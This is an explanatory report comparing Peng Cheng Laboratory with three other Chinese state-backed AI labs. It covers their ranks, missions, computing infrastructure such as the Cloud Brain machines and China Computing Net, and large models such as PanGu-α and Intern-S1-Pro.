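# Peng Cheng Laboratory compared with Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab and Zhongguancun Laboratory

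## China's national laboratories and the missions of the four institutions

Peng Cheng Laboratory is a state-backed research institution in Shenzhen, in Guangdong province, southern China. It works on communications networks, computing infrastructure and artificial intelligence (AI). Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing are also state-backed and have AI programmes. All four belong to a wave of laboratory-building that began in 2017. None is a university department or a company, although universities and companies helped to found some of them. Despite their similar names, the laboratories hold different places in China's research system, and they differ in who funds them and who sets their tasks.

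### The ranks

The highest rank is the national laboratory (国家实验室). Its present definition comes from a 2017 plan by the science ministry and two other central bodies, quoted in *我国省实验室的建设体系分析与相关建议研究* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a study of China's provincial laboratories. Under that definition, a national laboratory embodies the will of the state, carries out its mission and represents its scientific level. It is also a platform for international competition, a core support for national security, and a large research base that is at once "breakthrough, leading and platform" in type. Laboratories throughout the system use that last phrase, including some well below the top rank.

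National laboratories do large, interdisciplinary work and have hundreds or thousands of staff, according to *Controlling the Innovation Chain*, a report by the German think tank MERICS (Groenewegen-Lau and Laha, 2023). Key laboratories rank one level below and usually stick to a single discipline. They are far more numerous, with the same report giving an official figure of 533. Most began as research groups inside a university, an institute or a company. These groups applied for the title, which brought steady annual funding, subject to a review every five years. Key laboratories are also small. In *China's State Key Laboratory System*, Weinstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) found staff figures for 92 of the government-run ones, which had an average of 66 full-time employees.

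Since about 2021 the government has been sorting these "state key laboratories" (国家重点实验室) into a new series of "national key laboratories" (全国重点实验室), dropping those it considers of little use to national needs. Neither term means a national laboratory, and English names don't always match the new series. Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026) shows that a brain science laboratory that joined the new series in January 2025 still has "State Key Laboratory" in its English name.

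Provincial laboratories (省实验室) are outside this central hierarchy. Provinces began founding them in 2017, in direct response to the new definition of a national laboratory, and openly described them as a "reserve team" for that rank. Song and colleagues counted more than 100 by September 2022. The provincial government plans and approves each laboratory, and a city government usually organises it with local universities, institutes or firms. A council, generally chaired by the governor or a mayor, makes the major decisions, while a director, usually a member of one of the national academies, runs the research.

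"New-type research and development institution" (新型研发机构) is a form of organisation open to laboratories of any rank. According to Song and colleagues, the principle is that the state sets no administrative rank, grade or permanent staff quota for the institution, which leaves it freer than a traditional institute in hiring and pay. Shenzhen's earliest example was a research institute that Tsinghua University set up in the city, and SZBL, a biomedical laboratory in Shenzhen, names Peng Cheng among those that followed. The label indicates little about importance, since Guangdong alone had 251 province-level institutions of this type by 2020, according to the provincial government's science plan for 2021 to 2025, *广东省科技创新“十四五”规划*.

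### Why Beijing rebuilt the top rank

China opened its first national laboratory, a synchrotron radiation facility in Hefei, in 1984. By 2000 it had four, all attached to large scientific machines and mostly devoted to high-energy and nuclear physics. In 2006 the science ministry approved more than 15 new national laboratories, but Weinstein and colleagues report that only one of them, a marine science laboratory in Qingdao, existed by 2021. In the 2017 reform the ministry moved six of the seven older institutions into a separate category, the national research centre, which in effect freed the title "national laboratory" for a different kind of institution.

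Chinese leaders had concluded that their laboratories lagged behind foreign ones, and they wanted big institutions like those in America and Europe. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha put more weight on the central government's desire for control. Decades of local experiment had scattered research money across so many programmes, laboratories and development zones that the central government could no longer steer them. This became urgent after 2018, when it was clear that the United States could cut Chinese firms off from key technologies. The two explanations are broadly compatible, but a drive for scale would produce a few giant laboratories, whereas a drive for control would also put existing local laboratories under central direction. Peng Cheng's history looks more like the second.

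In 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee made self-reliance in science the strategic support for national development. The five-year plan of 2021 called for a group of national laboratories in major fields. The revised science law of 2022 gave national laboratories a prominent place among the country's "national strategic science and technology forces" and promised them stable support. Some of the new laboratories already existed by then. Guangdong's science plan records that the province had its first two by 2020.

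Beijing and the host province share the cost of a national laboratory. In the same plan, the Guangdong Provincial Government promises larger matching funds from the province and its cities, along with buildings, recruitment services and help in putting results to use. The research is to follow national strategic needs, so the province does not choose the tasks it helps pay for. Provinces still compete to host these laboratories, and Guangdong aims in the plan to win more of them, or "bases", which are outposts of national laboratories that may have their headquarters elsewhere.

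It is hard to establish which laboratories hold national laboratory rank. Weinstein and colleagues counted 20 institutions at the top level, seven of them research centres. A year later, Groenewegen-Lau and Laha also counted 20 but classed six as research centres. They warned that their list, which still included the 1984 synchrotron laboratory, was not comprehensive. In Song and colleagues' list of China's "provincial" laboratories, every entry for Beijing and Shanghai includes the word "national". Guangdong's plan counts two national laboratories in the province without naming them. *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*, an article in China Brief, a Washington research foundation's journal on China, remarks that the West knows much less about China's laboratories than China knows about America's. None of these works explains the lack of public information.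 The security role in the 2017 definition is a likely reason, and the laboratories are also hard to list because the system is being reorganised.

### Peng Cheng: a provincial laboratory that rose

Peng Cheng began as one of Guangdong's first four provincial laboratories, which the province launched on 22 December 2017. It was based in Shenzhen and its field was "cyberspace science and technology". Ye and Long (2017), reporting for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, named the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology as its main host. The partners included Tsinghua and Peking universities, the city's national supercomputing centre, two state-owned aerospace and electronics groups, and the companies Huawei, ZTE and Tencent. Guangdong's governor at the time, Ma Xingrui, said the province meant to develop candidates for national laboratory status.

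MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* dates the institution itself to 2018, when the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set it up as a new-type institution. The two dates are compatible because the first marks the start of the provincial programme and the second marks the laboratory's founding. Gao Wen, a computer scientist and Peking University professor, has led it from the beginning, and Informa Tech's *Wen Gao*, a speaker's biography for an event in June 2026, still lists him as director. The government planned to give the laboratory 13.5 billion yuan, the largest sum for any Guangdong laboratory in the table that Song and colleagues compiled from official websites.

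The official texts do not state directly when Peng Cheng Laboratory became a national laboratory, so the date has to be inferred. Its recruitment notice, *鹏城实验室*, describes it as a new-type institution for network communications approved by "the centre" (the central leadership) and as an important part of the national strategic science forces. The science law applies this last term to national laboratories. The laboratory was using the term by April 2021, when its admissions notice for doctoral students, *2021年南方科技大学-鹏城实验室联合培养博士研究生专项计划招生简章* (2021), called it a base platform of those forces in network information.

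Guangdong has two national laboratories. Exactly one works in medicine, according to the provincial government's plan for the health industry, *广东省培育未来生命健康产业集群行动计划*. The governor's annual report for 2026, *Report on the Work of the Guangdong Government* (Meng, 2026), discusses the province's "multi-tier laboratories", praising Guangzhou Laboratory for an influenza drug and, in the next sentence, Peng Cheng for advanced communications. Peng Cheng is therefore almost certainly the second national laboratory, and it had that rank by the end of 2020.

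However, a September 2022 list by Song and colleagues still described Peng Cheng as Guangdong's provincial laboratory for cyberspace science. The two titles probably don't conflict. The list gives "Peng Cheng Laboratory" as the short name of the provincial laboratory, so both titles belong to one institution, and nothing suggests that Guangdong withdrew the older title when the central authorities conferred the newer one. Guangdong had built the laboratory as a "reserve team" for national status, which it then gained.

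Peng Cheng's mixed origin shows in its staffing and doctoral training. It hires some people full-time and shares others with universities, and in a recruitment notice from about 2022 it claimed 31 academy members under such arrangements. The notice also describes 145,000 square metres of offices and a future campus of 2,039 mu, roughly 136 hectares. The laboratory's doctoral students receive their degrees from partner universities. Under the 2021 scheme with Southern University of Science and Technology, which had 30 places, students took courses at the university and wrote their theses on the laboratory's state research tasks. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *鹏城实验室与高校联合培养博士研究生国家专项计划* lists seven participating universities for 2022 and a plan to add at least five more the next year.

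### Zhejiang Lab, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhongguancun Laboratory

Zhejiang Lab (之江实验室) is the oldest of the four. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and the internet company Alibaba founded it in 2017. Song and colleagues consider it China's first provincial laboratory. They class it as a joint foundation, in which the government plans and funds the laboratory and its partners provide people and equipment. The planned budget was 10 billion yuan over five years. Wang Jian, the engineer who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, later became its director.

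Zhejiang Lab is thus a provincial laboratory. It is also a new-type institution, and one Chinese article cited by Song and colleagues presents it as Zhejiang's model of the form. It could also be a base of a national laboratory, as provincial status would not rule that out. Provinces build these laboratories with the declared aim of turning them into national laboratories, bases or members of a national laboratory's network. Song and colleagues record no such promotion for Zhejiang Lab, but their list does not track bases, so the omission is weak evidence that it is not one.

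Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) opened in July 2020. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, a pioneer of computer vision in China; Zhou Bowen succeeded him after Tang's death in December 2023. It is unclear how the laboratory relates to the name Pujiang Laboratory (浦江实验室). Song and colleagues list three national laboratories for Shanghai (Zhangjiang, Pujiang and Lingang) but do not list Shanghai AI Laboratory under its own name. Its internet domain is an abbreviation of "Pujiang lab", however, so there is clearly some link between the two.

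Pujiang and Shanghai AI Laboratory may be two names for one institution, as with Peng Cheng and the provincial cyberspace laboratory, or they may be two bodies that share people and premises. The evidence supports saying that Pujiang is a national laboratory and that Shanghai AI Laboratory has close ties to it, but a shared domain name is weak evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory is itself a national laboratory.

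The rank of Zhongguancun Laboratory (中关村实验室) is easier to establish than its mission. Song and colleagues list it as Zhongguancun National Laboratory, one of three national laboratories in Beijing, along with Changping and Huairou. Their list includes only laboratories that had formally opened and passed an expert review by September 2022, so Zhongguancun had opened by then. They don't give its founding date or field. Researchers affiliated with the laboratory publish a lot on internet architecture and network security, often with colleagues at Tsinghua University. This suggests that its core task is network security, though a publication record is weaker evidence than a charter.

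Zhongguancun Laboratory's name can also cause confusion, because Zhongguancun is a whole technology district. Qiyuan Lab, a separate AI laboratory under a major general of the People's Liberation Army, is in the same district. Its mission statement, quoted in China Brief, refers to the national will, the national mission and the national level, almost exactly the wording of the 2017 definition. Yet Song and colleagues do not list Qiyuan among Beijing's three national laboratories. An institution's use of official language is therefore poor proof of its rank. This also applies to Peng Cheng, because Guangdong's science plan prescribes the same "breakthrough, leading and platform" formula for ordinary provincial laboratories. The central approval that Peng Cheng reports is much better evidence of its rank.

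### What the state asked them to do

Peng Cheng Laboratory's mandate is primarily about networks. The laboratory lists its main directions as network communications, "cyberspace" and "network intelligence", and the national tasks it singles out are broadband communications and new kinds of network. AI falls under "network intelligence". The specialities for doctoral students include mobile, optical, deep-space and underwater communications, integrated circuits, high-performance computing and the laboratory's Cloud Brain computing system.

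That emphasis has lasted. Zhu's (2026) report on a United Nations telecommunications agency's AI summit in Geneva, *鹏城实验室成果亮相2026国际电信联盟全球峰会*, lists the core directions as new-generation communication networks and computing networks (networks that let users draw on distant computing power). Peng Cheng's exhibits there included a prototype base station for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and an AI system for monitoring risk in financial markets, a broad application of "network intelligence".

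Zhejiang Lab's mission seems looser, judging by the aims Zhejiang province sets for all such laboratories. They are meant to do forward-looking basic research and produce original results that also support local industry. The province wants them to serve three fields: "Internet Plus", life and health, and new materials. Zhejiang Lab, which has Alibaba among its founders, fits most naturally into the first.

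China Brief describes Peng Cheng, Zhejiang Lab and several other laboratories as parts of one state-funded network guided by the State Council's 2017 AI development plan. It suggests that they are centrally coordinated, because their notices for overseas recruits used similar wording and appeared within weeks of each other in early 2024. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the notices were for the same national fund for young scientists abroad. Laboratories applying to one fund in the same season would use similar wording whether or not anyone coordinated their research.

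Peng Cheng has "cyberspace" in both its provincial title and its three directions, which brings it close to Zhongguancun Laboratory if network security is indeed the Beijing laboratory's task. "Network intelligence" is broad enough to cover most of what an AI laboratory does, so Peng Cheng's mandate allows it to work in Shanghai's field. The other laboratories' mandates have no comparable overlap with Peng Cheng's in communications, because only Peng Cheng has a stated national assignment to build the next generation of networks.

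## Computing power each laboratory owns, shares or plans

Peng Cheng Laboratory's computing programme combines its two main fields, networks and AI. The laboratory builds its own large AI machines, the Pengcheng Cloud Brain series, and leads China Computing Net, a project to link computing centres across the country so that users can draw on machines they don't own.

Chinese sources usually give the size of such machines in petaflops, or "P", each equal to a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. The figure means little without the precision, the number of bits used to store each value, because chips work much faster on shorter, less exact numbers. AI training mostly uses 16-bit numbers ("half precision") or shorter ones, while scientific simulation traditionally uses 64-bit numbers.

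### The Cloud Brain machines

Peng Cheng's first Cloud Brain ran on Nvidia graphics processors, and its second used Huawei's Ascend AI chips. According to *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*, a 2019 announcement on the Shanghai news site SHINE, the first phase had 100 petaflops and the partners planned to reach 1,000 in 2020. The core of the machine was an Atlas 900, a cluster that Huawei offered in sizes from 256 to 1,024 petaflops at half precision. The planned 1,000 petaflops therefore corresponds to a full-size Atlas 900 and is almost certainly a half-precision figure.

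On 8 July 2026 the Cloud Brain project won a first-class State Science and Technology Progress Award for Cloud Brain II and its software. Peng Cheng was the lead winner, and its partners included Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University (Xiong, 2026, *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新*, *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily*). The newspaper describes Cloud Brain II and its software as the first very large AI computing system built entirely from Chinese technology.

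By 2026 a machine of 1,000 petaflops was no longer large, and the argument for the prize depends mainly on what the design led to. Xiong credits the design with guiding the construction of 25 AI computing centres, including those in Beijing and Wuhan. Companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile later built more than ten Ascend clusters of at least 10,000 cards each (a card is a plug-in unit with an AI processor). Xiong also writes that the project supports the training of more than half of China's large models. That claim is hard to assess, because "support" could mean anything from training a model on an Ascend cluster to using one of the project's software tools.

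Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, announced in November 2023 that Cloud Brain III would use the new Ascend 910C chip, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). The system was to have up to 16,000 petaflops of computing power, and the laboratory expected it to be "probably" the world's largest AI computing platform. In June 2026 the news agency Cailian Press still gave its planned capacity as 16,000 petaflops, in *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026). It also reported that Cloud Brain III is Shenzhen's only project on the national list of major science facilities for 2021 to 2025.

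In mid-October 2026, at the time of a conference on computing networks in Shenzhen, 10,000 petaflops of the machine's computing power, five-eighths of the planned capacity, went into trial operation, according to 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026). The project has entered a stage of "building while operating". 睿思网 is an infrastructure and property news account on a finance website, so this is weaker evidence than the reports of the plan, but the figure is plausible because the machine's storage was already working in June.

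### What the storage record measures

In June 2026 Cloud Brain III took first place on the IO500, a world ranking of storage systems, with a score of 603,334. The IO500 doesn't test AI arithmetic, so the record doesn't show that Cloud Brain III is the world's fastest AI computer.

The score combines two measurements. The first is bandwidth, the rate at which the system reads and writes data. The second is metadata performance, the rate at which it handles operations such as creating, finding and deleting files. Huawei (2026), which supplied the storage, gives a bandwidth of 8,291.11 gibibytes a second and a metadata rate of 43,903,983.64 thousand operations a second. The score is the geometric mean of the two, that is, the square root of their product:

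√(8,291.11 × 43,903,983.64) ≈ 603,334

Under this formula, doubling either measurement raises the score by about 41%. A system can therefore rank much higher by improving its metadata performance alone. Lockwood (2026), a storage specialist whose employer sells AI technology, describes the IO500 in *ISC'26 recap* as "essentially a metadata performance leaderboard".

Good storage still matters for AI because processors sit idle if training data arrives too slowly, and long training runs have to save their progress so that they can resume after a fault. Peng Cheng has been strong in storage for some time. CGTN (2022) reported that Cloud Brain II came second on the list in June 2022.

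The IO500 committee also keeps separate "research" and "production" lists. Lockwood explains that the committee split the ranking because some earlier Chinese entries were experimental file systems tuned so closely to the test that they needed to be kept apart from systems in ordinary use. Cloud Brain III led the research list and the full list, while a system from the Chinese computer maker Sugon led the production list, according to StorageNewsletter's *ISC 2026*. Peng Cheng's result is still valid, and Huawei sells the storage as a product. But the research list tests the limits of performance, as Huawei's own account says, and everyday users may see much less. These rankings are as of June 2026, and the committee publishes new lists twice a year, according to its call for entries (IO500, 2026).

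### Three large machines in Shenzhen

Two other big machines started up or became public in Shenzhen in 2026, and it is easy to mistake either for Peng Cheng's.

| Machine | Processors | Stated speed | Precision | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain III | Ascend 910C | 16,000 petaflops planned, 10,000 in trial operation | Unstated, probably 16-bit | Trial operation from October |
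| City AI cluster | About 14,000 Ascend 910C cards | 14,000 petaflops | Unstated, probably 16-bit | Full size from March |
| LineShine | LX2, a Chinese general-purpose processor | 2,198 petaflops, measured | 64-bit | First on the TOP500 list in June |

The city cluster has a 3,000-petaflops first phase and an 11,000-petaflops second phase that started up on 26 March, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*. Neither that article nor Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) connects it with Peng Cheng. The two projects are in the same city and use the same chip, but they differ in size and starting date. Without better evidence of a link, the 14,000 petaflops should not count towards Peng Cheng's total.

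The LineShine supercomputer is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, according to *June 2026* (TOP500, 2026), an edition of the world ranking of supercomputers. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) names the centre and a Shenzhen cloud computing company as the machine's designers and builders. The centre was one of Peng Cheng Laboratory's founding partners, but that does not mean the laboratory owns LineShine.

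LineShine also shows that petaflops figures can mislead when they are for different numerical precisions. On paper, the part of Cloud Brain III now on trial is more than four times as fast as LineShine. TOP500 lists 13,789,440 cores for LineShine, or 45,360 processors with 304 cores each. Lockwood gives each processor a peak of 60.3 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflops) at 64-bit precision and 240 at 16-bit. LineShine's theoretical peak at 16-bit precision would therefore be about 10,900 petaflops, roughly level with that part of Cloud Brain III. Counting 8-bit integer operations instead, at 960 trillion a second per processor, would raise the number to about 43,500. The 2,198 petaflops in the table for LineShine is also a measured result, while figures for AI clusters are normally theoretical peaks.

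Neither Ascend machine is very large by national standards. China's total AI computing capacity reached 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March 2026, the news site Huanqiu reported. If that total uses the same precision, the finished Cloud Brain III would add less than 1%. *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号* (Zhao, 2026) describes a domestic machine with 100,000 AI cards that the Chinese computer industry showed in July. Cloud Brain III would need about 16,000 cards at about one petaflops each, the rate implied by DIGITIMES Asia's figures for the city cluster. Cailian Press expects Cloud Brain III to be China's largest single "major science facility" for research on trillion-parameter models. That may be true within that official category, but it would not be the country's largest AI computer.

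### What 10,000 petaflops could train

AI researchers often measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. A rough calculation for the part of Cloud Brain III in trial operation follows.

- 10,000 petaflops is 10¹⁹ operations a second at peak.
- At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the machine does 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.
- Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds.
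- The total is 4 × 10¹⁸ × 2.6 × 10⁶, or about 10²⁵ operations.

"Utilisation" here means the share of the peak arithmetic rate that goes into training the model. Processors lose time waiting for data and for one another. DIGITIMES Asia gives a utilisation rate of 92% for the city cluster in a discussion of demand. That figure most likely refers to how much of the cluster customers have booked, which can reach 100% even when the cluster runs well below its peak speed.

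The calculation also assumes that Peng Cheng counts petaflops at 16-bit precision. This is likely because, as Lockwood notes, the Ascend 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. If the 10,000 petaflops were instead a count of 8-bit integer operations, the result for 16-bit training would be perhaps half as large.

The most generous assumption is that one job has all of Cloud Brain III for a month. It is a national research facility whose stated purposes include scientific research as well as training large models, so many teams will want time on it. Faults would also interrupt the run. The first phase of the city cluster had a daily failure rate of 0.3 per thousand. If that rate is per card, a job on 10,000 cards would lose about three a day.

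One yardstick for a very large training run is 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American developers to report runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On the assumptions above, Peng Cheng would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ with the present machine and about 180 days with the finished one. Cloud Brain III is therefore large enough for a serious training run, but too small to repeat one quickly or to run several at once. A leading developer also needs computing power for the many experiments before the final run, and the 10²⁵ figure leaves nothing for those.

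### China Computing Net

Besides owning a large machine, Peng Cheng leads China Computing Net in collaboration with Huawei. The network is meant to link AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers and to distribute their capacity like a public utility. It is part of a larger government programme, begun in 2021, to integrate computing resources nationwide. According to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* (2024), the network combines different kinds of chips and tries to use them more efficiently. This is attractive to China, which cannot freely buy the best American processors and has a mixture of domestic chips and stockpiled American ones. Some of these chips will be idle in one city while researchers in another wait for a machine.

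Distance limits what such a network can do. Huanqiu reports that a signal can travel between any two of China's eight national computing hubs within 20 milliseconds, which is quick enough to send a job to a centre with free capacity. But processors working on one model exchange results constantly, and SHINE reports delays of microseconds inside the Atlas 900, thousands of times shorter. The network's total capacity therefore can't be treated as that of a single computer. Most of the gain will come from finding each job a suitable machine. A job can be split between cities, but this requires methods that reduce the traffic between sites.

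Early users of Peng Cheng's own infrastructure included Huawei, which developed its PanGu language models with it, and Baidu, which worked with the laboratory on a way of training models collaboratively through the cloud. Wider access is a long way off. Gao once predicted that "in a few years, computing power will be like today's electricity", with users simply paying for what they need. In July 2026 he gave a much slower timetable, which the brokerage site Webull carried in machine translation. Gao described three stages:

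1. Gathering information on the available machines. This is 70% complete, and a live database now covers 70% of the country's computing resources. It goes to the National Data Administration, the government's data agency.
2. Shared computing for particular groups of users, closed to the general public. Gao expects this to take about five years.
3. Opening the network to everyone, once billing and management are ready. Full implementation may take ten or twenty years.

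By this account, the network's clearest current use is as an inventory for state planners, who can see how busy each centre is and stop a city from building a new one next to a half-empty one. The network is still far from working as a utility. Gao's 70% refers to machines that the database covers, not to capacity that China Computing Net can allocate. Zhu reported that in July Peng Cheng invited foreign research institutions and universities to help set up a "World Computing Net" alliance.

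MERICS sees promise in pooling scarce chips but warns that poor coordination and bureaucratic infighting could lead to fragmented, wasteful investment, as in some earlier Chinese infrastructure programmes. More than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023, and the head of the National Data Administration cautioned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction.

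Later events give this warning some support. A second network, the National Supercomputing Internet, opened its core site in Zhengzhou on 9 July 2026. Zhao reports that the site's 100,000 cards were fully in use within a week and that the network has more than 1.4 million registered users. China thus has at least two large projects for sharing computing power, and the one Peng Cheng leads is well behind the other in serving outside users. The two could still become parts of one system, as the government intends. The full load at Zhengzhou also suggests that the shortage of computing power is real, which makes wasted capacity elsewhere a more serious problem.

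### The US Entity List

The United States added Peng Cheng to its Entity List in January 2025. American suppliers need a government licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to an organisation on this list. Huawei has been on it since 2019.

The listing probably has little direct effect on the Cloud Brain machines. Peng Cheng had already moved to Ascend chips with Cloud Brain II, and Gao had chosen the Ascend 910C for Cloud Brain III more than a year before the listing. The laboratory is limited by how many advanced chips Huawei can obtain, which depends much more on American controls on chipmaking than on Peng Cheng's own status.

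Other Chinese computing centres have had a similar experience. Lockwood recounts a talk by James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with institutions that later appeared on the Entity List. Lockwood himself concludes that the bans pushed China into developing its own supply chain, and he cites LineShine as proof. But he acknowledges that the builders have not disclosed who manufactured LineShine's processors, and that some of the work may have relied on foreign factories.

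The listing is more likely to harm peripheral parts of Peng Cheng's work. It makes it harder to replace or add American processors, which matters because the laboratory's network is supposed to manage many kinds of chip. It may also discourage joint research. An American colleague told Lockwood that papers written with Chinese research centres already attract official scrutiny. Open-source software is less exposed, and MERICS thought Washington was unlikely to extend export controls to it.

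### The other three laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory works on the same problem of mixed hardware as China Computing Net, but through software. Each brand of AI chip has its own programming tools and its own way of passing data between processors, so code written for one often fails or runs slowly on another. The laboratory's DeepLink software sits between the model and the hardware and lets developers train on chips from several makers. DeepLink makes existing machines more useful but adds no petaflops, so it cannot be compared directly with Peng Cheng's hardware figures.

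Besides its computing centre on the ground, Zhejiang Lab is developing the "Three-Body" constellation, a group of satellites meant to analyse images and other data in orbit so that they need to send down only the results. It launched the first of them in May 2025. Makers of this kind of hardware usually measure its computing power in low-precision integer operations, and satellites have little electrical power and limited cooling. Even a large total for the constellation would therefore not be comparable with the capacity of Cloud Brain III, whose processors sit in one place and can train a single large model together.

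Most of Zhongguancun Laboratory's known research on networks and their security needs far less AI hardware than training large models does, so the laboratory has less obvious reason to build a machine as large as Peng Cheng's.

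## Large models the four laboratories have produced

A laboratory with a machine like Cloud Brain II can help make a large AI model by training it alone, training it jointly with a company, or lending the machine to a developer without working on the model. Press reports often don't distinguish between these roles. This overstates Peng Cheng Laboratory's role in particular, because much of its contribution has been providing the machine.

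Training a large model begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Many developers avoid most of the cost of pre-training by downloading another developer's open-weight model and training it further. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab have both done this, usually with models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Peng Cheng's joint models of 2021

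PanGu-α was a Chinese language model with 207 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model from the American company OpenAI. GPT-3 was trained mainly on English text, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's service.

The team began with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. About 65% of the final collection came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 27% from e-books. The team removed web pages that were less than 60% Chinese characters or contained more than three of 724 "sensitive words". To set the filters, it trained a small model on samples of the filtered text and preferred settings that made the model better at predicting a clean test set.

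The parameters alone took up about 750 gigabytes, while a single processor had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. The team therefore divided the work among 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips along three lines at once:

- It cut the model's 64 layers into 16 consecutive stages of four layers and gave each stage to a different server.
- Within a server, it cut the large parameter tables of each layer into eight slices.
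- It ran 16 copies of this whole arrangement, each on a different share of the training text.

Multiplying these gives 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048. The layout depends on the speed of the connections. Slices of one layer exchange data constantly, so they sit inside one server, where the links are fastest. The 16 copies sit in different racks, connected by the slowest links, because they can combine their results while other calculations continue. Spreading the training algorithm's records across the copies saved memory, as did discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed.

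Partway through training, the team moved the run to 1,024 chips to free the rest for other experiments. The model's prediction error was still falling when training stopped, so more training would probably have improved the model. On unseen text, the full model had a perplexity of 15.59, against 17.69 for a 13-billion-parameter version (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). But Zeng and colleagues ran their broad set of language tests only on the two smaller versions, so the evidence for the largest model was mostly its perplexity and some sample texts.

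PanGu-α was a joint model that used Huawei's chips, programming framework and cloud platform. Later that year, Sun, Wang and colleagues' *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021), a paper on a model by the internet company Baidu, listed PanGu-α's first author, Wei Zeng, as a Peng Cheng researcher. Huawei kept the PanGu name for its own later models, which should not count as Peng Cheng's.

ERNIE 3.0 Titan had 260 billion parameters and was trained on text and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked items. Baidu supplied the design, the framework and a 4-terabyte collection of Chinese text. It trained the model on its own Nvidia processors and on Peng Cheng's Ascend cluster. The Ascend chips were slow at starting many small calculations, so Baidu's software gave the model's smaller layers a different share of the hardware on that cluster. With this change, Sun and colleagues got about 2.1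 times the throughput using 22% more chips.

Four of the paper's authors were from Peng Cheng, including the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, so the laboratory did more than provide a computer. However, Baidu had a much larger role in this model than Huawei had in PanGu-α. The model was still in training when the paper came out, so the test results on 68 datasets are for an unfinished version.

### Pengcheng Mind and the July 2026 claim

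Peng Cheng introduced Pengcheng Mind (鹏城·脑海), its later series of general language models, in 2023. The series is the clearest case of the laboratory training a model of its own. The main model had 200 billion parameters, focused on Chinese and ran on Cloud Brain II. Peng Cheng offered the series through OpenI, an open-source platform it helps run.

Peng Cheng's main model had therefore not grown in size since PanGu-α. When Shanghai AI Laboratory compared its own models with Chinese and American rivals in March and August 2026, it did not include Pengcheng Mind. Developers generally pick prominent rivals, so the omission suggests that the series has little standing among leading models. The omission is poor evidence on whether Peng Cheng released newer versions in 2025 or 2026.

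The largest claim made for Peng Cheng's influence is a press report that its Cloud Brain project supports more than half of China's large models. The Chinese wording is "full-chain support" for the training and large-scale use of these models, and Xiong gives two examples, iFlytek's Spark and China Mobile's Jiutian. The article introduces the project's achievements with "it is understood" (据悉) and names no source for the figure.

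The word "use" makes the claim very broad, because a model trained on Nvidia processors could still be counted if a customer later ran it on Ascend chips. This can happen easily. *Intern-S2-Preview 昇腾 NPU 适配验证报告* (2026), a test report on the code-sharing site GitCode, describes running one of Shanghai AI Laboratory's models on two Ascend processors. The article also doesn't list the models on which "more than half" is based.

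The claim is believable if it means that most Chinese developers have used Ascend hardware or its software somewhere. Xiong reports shipments of more than a million of the related chips. For most of these developers' models, Peng Cheng's role was to co-design a type of computer that other people bought. The claim does not mean that Peng Cheng trained the models, helped to design them or lent its machine for them.

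### Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern models

Shanghai AI Laboratory has a much fuller record of models. InternLM, its family of general language models, began in 2023 as a joint effort with the AI company SenseTime and several universities. InternVL handles images as well as text. Intern-S1 and its successors also handle scientific material such as molecular formulas, protein sequences and instrument readings. The laboratory uses models from one family to help develop others. For its science model of early 2026, it used a 241-billion-parameter InternVL model to write descriptions of figures in scientific papers.

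*Intern-S1* (2025) reports pre-training on more than 2.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific data. For the model, Shanghai AI Laboratory attached its own image encoder to the 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. It released a smaller version, Intern-S1-mini, at the same time.

The next model, Intern-S1-Pro, has a trillion parameters, and the laboratory released its weights on 4 February 2026. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that splits parts of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time. The model selects eight of its 512 experts afresh for every token, and nobody assigns the experts subjects. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) is therefore misleading when it likens them to specialists from different fields waiting for a suitable problem. About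 22 billion parameters are active at a time, so running the model takes far less arithmetic than if it used all of them.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes how the laboratory built the model by quadrupling the number of experts in Intern-S1 and training the result on 6 trillion more tokens. The laboratory sorted the experts into eight groups and had the model use one from each. With one group on each device, every device gets the same amount of work, whereas unrestricted selection can overload one device until it runs out of memory. Each group also had to start with copies of the experts that Intern-S1 used most. In a trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, a different starting arrangement lowered performance by more than 20 points.

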